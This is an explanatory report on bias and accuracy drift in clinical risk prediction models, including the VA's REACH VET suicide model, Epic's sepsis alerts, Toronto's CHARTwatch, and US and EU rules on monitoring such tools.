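*Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2024 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project, reported that the model favoured white men. The model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no group of women. It also left out partner violence and military sexual trauma, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. When VA staff ask about sexual trauma during service, about one in three women and one in 50 men report it. *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*, a longer version of the article in The Markup, adds that the model left out sexual orientation and transgender identity, although VA researchers had linked both to suicide risk.

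Matthew Miller, who directed suicide prevention at the VA, told the newsroom that the department had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, but left it out because it was not among the strongest predictors. Being a man, especially a white man, predicted suicide better than clinical factors that mainly affect women. Divorce and bereavement predicted suicide in men but not in women. A VA official later denied that the tool prioritised men, but acknowledged in Nextgov/FCW's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* that "being male does have a positive value" in the model.

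The number of men flagged could be correct, because men's risk is higher and the same cut-off applies to everyone. In 2023, the suicide rate was 37.8 per 100,000 among male veterans and 13.9 among female veterans, according to *VA Releases Newest Veteran Suicide Data* (2026). A more serious possibility is that the model gave low scores to some women at very high risk because it lacked the information that would have identified them.

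The VA's reply does not rule this out, because a variable can be a weak predictor across all patients but a strong one among women. Suppose that 1,000 patients die by suicide, 50 of them women, and that trauma doubles the risk in both sexes. If a third of female patients and 2% of male patients have experienced trauma, it will appear in the records of 25 of the 50 women who died and about 37 of the 950 men. Trauma would then be recorded in half of the women's deaths but only about 6% of all deaths. A method that chooses inputs by how much they improve predictions for everyone could easily drop it.

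Incomplete records weaken such a variable further. Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans, a charity that had criticised the model two months before the investigation, objected that the VA was calling trauma insignificant when many veterans never report it. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* cites anonymous surveys suggesting that more than two in three women may have experienced it. If trauma doubles the risk, and two thirds of women have experienced it but only half of those report it, then women with a report in their record have only 1.33 times the risk of the others, because half of the others have unreported trauma.

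A separate model for women could weight such factors properly, but it would be trained on far fewer deaths. The VA could also have kept one model and let the weight of trauma differ by sex, as it already did for divorce.

The investigation examined the model's design. It did not measure how accurate the model was for women or white men, or whether its accuracy had changed, so its findings are not evidence of fairness drift. The VA tracks flagged patients and their outcomes on a monthly dashboard, but declined to give the newsroom those data without a Freedom of Information Act request.

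### The suicide rate among women veterans

Part of the alarm came from a sudden rise in veteran suicides between 2020 and 2021, when the age-adjusted rate rose by 24.1% among women and 6.3% among men. The next year's figures drew less attention. The women's rate fell by 24.1% between 2021 and 2022, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *2024 National Veteran Suicide Prevent Report Part 1* (2024). That left the rate about 6% below its 2020 level. It then rose slightly in 2023, from 13.7 to 13.9 per 100,000. *Suicide rate among military veterans sees little change, VA data shows* (Slayton, 2026) reports that in 2024 the rate rose among women aged 55 to 74 and fell among women of other ages.

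After the decline, the suicide rate in 2022 was still 92% higher among women veterans than among other women, and 44% higher among male veterans than among other men, according to RAND's *Suicide Among Veterans*.

For a frozen model, this history would look like fast drift in both directions. Suppose the model had been right on average for both sexes in 2020, VA patients followed the national pattern, and none of the model's inputs reflected that pattern. The O:E ratio would have been 1.24 for women and 1.06 for men in 2021, and the women's ratio would have dropped to 0.94 in 2022. A team that had raised every woman's predicted risk by 24% based on the 2021 figures would have overestimated women's risk by about a third in 2022.

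Suicide counts also change after publication. The VA first reported 6,398 veteran suicides for 2023 and later raised the number to 6,662. Anyone who updated a model with the first count would have used a figure about 4% too low.

### Version 2.0

The VA began using a new version of the model in June 2025. It added military sexual trauma and partner violence as inputs, and removed race and ethnicity. While planning it, the department also considered adding pregnancy, endometriosis, fibroids and ovarian cysts. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, a summary of the research paper on the new version, describes a combination of several models with 650 inputs, based on 2016 to 2019 data from more than 7 million veterans.

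The laboratory reports that version 2.0 finds more cases than the old version and has "equitable performance across demographic groups". The summary gives no figures by sex or race, so readers cannot tell from it whether sensitivity or calibration was equal across groups, or how many women's deaths the comparison included. A VA spokesperson said in 2024 that the department was testing every candidate model for fair risk estimates across the main demographic groups.

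Even a good result on those data would not show how accurate the model is now. Its newest records were more than five years old when it went into use, and they predated the pandemic and the rise and fall in women's suicides.

A racial gap can also remain after race is removed from a model's inputs. The surgical models for veterans did not use race, yet false alarms for pneumonia grew faster among Black patients than among White ones. If White veterans have a higher suicide risk than other veterans with the same records, a model without race will tend to underestimate their risk and overestimate the risk of the others. Some of the 650 inputs describe the area where a patient lives and may provide some of the same information as race. Measuring how much difference the change made would require results by race.

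Such an analysis is feasible. Harris and colleagues measured the old model's accuracy for veterans in contact with the courts, jails or prisons, a group that averaged 3.4 suicides a month. More than 800,000 women use VA services, and about nine of them would die by suicide each month at the rate for all women veterans. Estimates for women would still be rough, and at its overall sensitivity the old model would have flagged only about two of the roughly 110 women who died in a year. Counting attempts as well would give a much steadier estimate.

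The study of veterans with legal problems also shows how much a model's sensitivity for a group depends on how many of its members the model flags. The old model flagged 1.5% of these veterans, 15 times the overall share, and the flagged group included about 18% of their suicides instead of 2%. Because there were so few deaths, the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 43%. The researchers concluded that the model was still not meaningfully more accurate for this group. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* describes work to refit the model for these veterans.

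### A sepsis alert that one health system paused

In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a maker of record software, supplies the model to many hospitals. Nurses had complained of too many alerts three to four weeks after the first Covid-19 patient arrived.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the weeks that fell three weeks before and three weeks after the first Covid-19 case. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9% to 21%.

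Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had fewer patients. They had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If only patients without alerts had stayed away, the number of alerts would have remained at 953 a day, and the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14%. The further rise to 21% came from additional alerts.

Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct, so the rise does not prove that the model had become less accurate. They point out that even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis. They did not compare patients by sex, race or age, so it is unknown whether the extra alerts were concentrated in some groups, or who lost a useful warning when Michigan switched the model off.

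### CHARTwatch

CHARTwatch is an early warning system on the general medical wards of a large teaching hospital in Toronto. It predicts whether a patient will die in hospital or need intensive care. When it raises an alert, staff follow a set procedure for reassessing the patient, though they can deviate from the procedure. Researchers compared patients from before the system's introduction with patients from late 2020 to mid-2022, and worked out which of the earlier patients it would have flagged.

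Sensitivity was similar across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood. Specificity was lower for the oldest patients but did not differ meaningfully between the other groups. The oldest patients therefore had more false alarms and unnecessary reassessments. As with men in the veterans' surgery models, the lower specificity may reflect their higher risk rather than a fault in the model.

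The researchers also looked at what staff did, which few fairness studies do. Nurses recorded vital signs more often in every group. Among homeless patients, the share with a new order recording whether they wanted resuscitation rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, while the share among other patients did not change significantly. A set procedure may have prompted conversations that staff had neglected. The death rate among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall, but the change was not significant within any single group.

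These findings are reassuring about sex and homelessness, but the study has limits. Patients were not randomly assigned, and the pandemic changed hospital care between the two periods, although the researchers excluded Covid-19 admissions. The hospital had no reliable data on race, gender identity or language, so the researchers used neighbourhood figures as proxies for race and income. They also pooled data from the whole period of use, so the study can show whether gaps existed but not whether they grew between 2020 and 2022.

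Just keeping such a system running takes continuous work. *From compute to care* reports that CHARTwatch was unavailable for 52.5 of its first 14,016 hours. Planned maintenance accounted for 20 of those hours, and unexpected database or network faults caused most of the rest. Hospital staff notice at once when a system stops, but no error message appears when it slowly becomes less accurate for one patient group.

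### How many hospitals test their models

Many hospitals buy a model from the company that supplies their record software, and they may receive little information about how it performs for different patients. Epic's Deterioration Index, another early warning score, has spread to hundreds of hospitals since 2017. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (Byrd et al., 2023) noted that the vendor did not report the index's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. Byrd et al. tested it at eight hospitals in the American Midwest. The bias measures they used were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who had chosen not to disclose their ethnicity.

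The second result complicates monitoring by group, because the records list no racial or ethnic group for people who decline to give one. A hospital that tracks only the named groups would overlook them.

A model can be used for years without anyone checking it for bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* examined four readmission scores, LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and Johns Hopkins ACG. These had been available for more than a decade, but researchers had tested them for bias little or not at all.

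Surveys suggest that local testing is common but incomplete. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, about 65% of US hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. In the 2024 survey, roughly four in five reported testing for accuracy and three in four for bias. These figures are self-reported, and a hospital could truthfully say that it tests for bias after a single check before a model went into use. They therefore don't measure how many hospitals would notice a gap between patient groups that opened later.

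### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device. Its list of AI-enabled devices had 1,016 entries in March 2025, according to Guan and colleagues' review of how medical AI deteriorates. Many hospital risk scores fall outside FDA review because US law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions.

Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe each change, how the manufacturer will make and test it, and its benefits and risks, including the risk of bias. This removes an obstacle to retraining, but it does not require a manufacturer to retrain a model that has become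 less accurate for women, or to publish results by group every year.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect drift. The request created no reporting requirements.

US healthcare organisations that receive federal health funding must not discriminate, and a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act extends this duty to their use of tools that support decisions about patients. From May 2025, organisations had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule does not specify accuracy tests by group or how often to repeat them. Checking inputs would also miss a model that does not use race but is less accurate for some racial groups.

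The European Union's AI Act is closer to requiring continued checks. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale. Neither article requires a regular breakdown of results by sex, age or ethnicity. A provider could reasonably conclude that it needs one to meet Article 9, but the Act lets it choose the method.

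The Act's original timetable applied these duties to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, from August 2027, and to most other high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products and December 2027 for the other systems. Vendors and hospitals need to check which date covers each product.

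### Who can update a model, who pays and who has the data

The organisation that notices a problem often cannot fix it. Davis and colleagues explain in their 2022 article on maintaining models that some licences forbid hospitals from recalibrating or retraining a vendor's model. Vendors may also not disclose how they trained the model, which makes it harder to design a local correction. A hospital that cannot correct the model can report the problem, switch the model off or wait for the next release. Davis and colleagues want licences to allow more local updating and vendors to publish their maintenance plans.

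They also argue that who should maintain a model depends on its purpose. If a health system uses a score to compare hospitals, a central team should maintain one version, because local recalibration would hide a hospital's poor results. If clinicians use the score to treat individuals, it should be accurate for local patients, which favours local maintenance.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites interviews with 21 leaders at 15 US medical centres, who said sepsis tools were complex and took a lot of staff time. A small hospital needs many of the same skills as a large one but spreads the expense over fewer patients. If each hospital pays for its own monitoring, small hospitals will probably do the least. A vendor could spread the cost over all its customers, but it has little commercial reason to look for gaps in accuracy between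 patient groups unless customers or regulators ask it to.

Neither the hospital nor the vendor usually has all the data needed to monitor a model. A hospital has its patients' outcomes, but too few from small groups. The vendor serves many hospitals but may not receive outcomes or reliable records of race. Davis and colleagues suggest that hospitals could monitor models together through existing health information exchanges. Ten hospitals with 20 relevant cases each would have 200 in total, but they would need to record groups and outcomes in the same way. Differences between hospitals could also hide a decline in accuracy at one of them.

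The VA built REACH VET and can change it. It also holds the records of millions of patients and receives national data on causes of death, so it is better placed than almost any other health system to publish results by sex and race each year. In 2024 it declined to share data on flagged veterans, which suggests that the obstacle to publishing such results is sometimes policy rather than statistics.

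### When to pause or retire a model

Hospitals have no agreed rule for how large a gap between patient groups should be before they pause a model. The decision depends partly on what would happen without the model. Suppose nurses call flagged patients after discharge, and the model's sensitivity falls from 70% to 50% for women but stays at 70% for men. Among 100 women and 100 men who need a call, the model still finds 120 people. Switching it off would close the gap but leave all 120 without a call, unless the nurses had another way to find them. The hospital would do better to keep using the model while preparing an update, and in the meantime either lower the threshold for flagging women or review their records by hand.

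The case for pausing a system is stronger when its flags can cause harm, as when surgeons advise flagged patients against an operation. It is also stronger when the system's benefit is doubtful. Wong and colleagues noted that sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved patients' outcomes, so Michigan may have lost little by pausing its alerts when nurses were overwhelmed.

When a model seems to become less accurate, staff should first check whether its performance or its use has changed. Davis and colleagues followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, clinicians had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one such case. In February 2021, the number jumped to 136 because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader set of patients. Among the kind of patients it was first used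 for, the number was still 22. A rule that automatically switches off a model when this number rises might have switched off one whose performance had barely changed. If the added patients had been mostly women, the jump could also have looked like a decline in accuracy for women.

The Michigan nurses noticed the flood of alerts themselves. Davis and colleagues expect clinicians to recognise some failing tools before statistical monitoring detects them, and they recommend giving clinicians a way to report problems. But nurses can't easily notice missing alerts, and a growing number of missed cases among women would be spread over many wards and months. Staff reports therefore complement measuring missed cases by group but cannot replace it.

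An old model can stay in use simply because nobody has decided to remove it. A hospital could give every model an end date and require recent results for each main patient group before extending that date. Under such a policy, REACH VET's first version would have been reviewed several times in its eight years of use. Reviewers would also need to consider whether a simpler tool, or no tool, would now serve patients better.

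### Whether frequent updates confuse clinicians

Clinicians learn what a score means from experience. If a doctor considers a 15% risk worrying, an update that gives the same kind of patient 11% can mislead that doctor for a while. Retraining can also change individual patients' predictions without improving accuracy. The leaders in the sepsis interviews reported more distrust and confusion about machine-learning tools than about rule-based ones. This gives some support to this objection, although the interviews were about introducing tools rather than updating them.

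The risk of an update depends on what clinicians see. REACH VET gives them the names of patients who need attention, so an update changes who is on the list but not how to read it. The American College of Surgeons' risk calculator gives surgeons a percentage, and a banner on its web page announces recent updates and invites comments. Davis and colleagues consider a banner enough for a modest update, but not for a major revision or for bringing a model back after a pause.

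A hospital can also limit disruption by grouping small changes into scheduled releases and correcting urgent errors immediately. The notice to clinicians should explain how the changes affect each patient group. For example, if predicted risks have fallen by a fifth for men and hardly at all for women, surgeons who are told only that the model has improved may keep interpreting the predictions for both groups as they did before.
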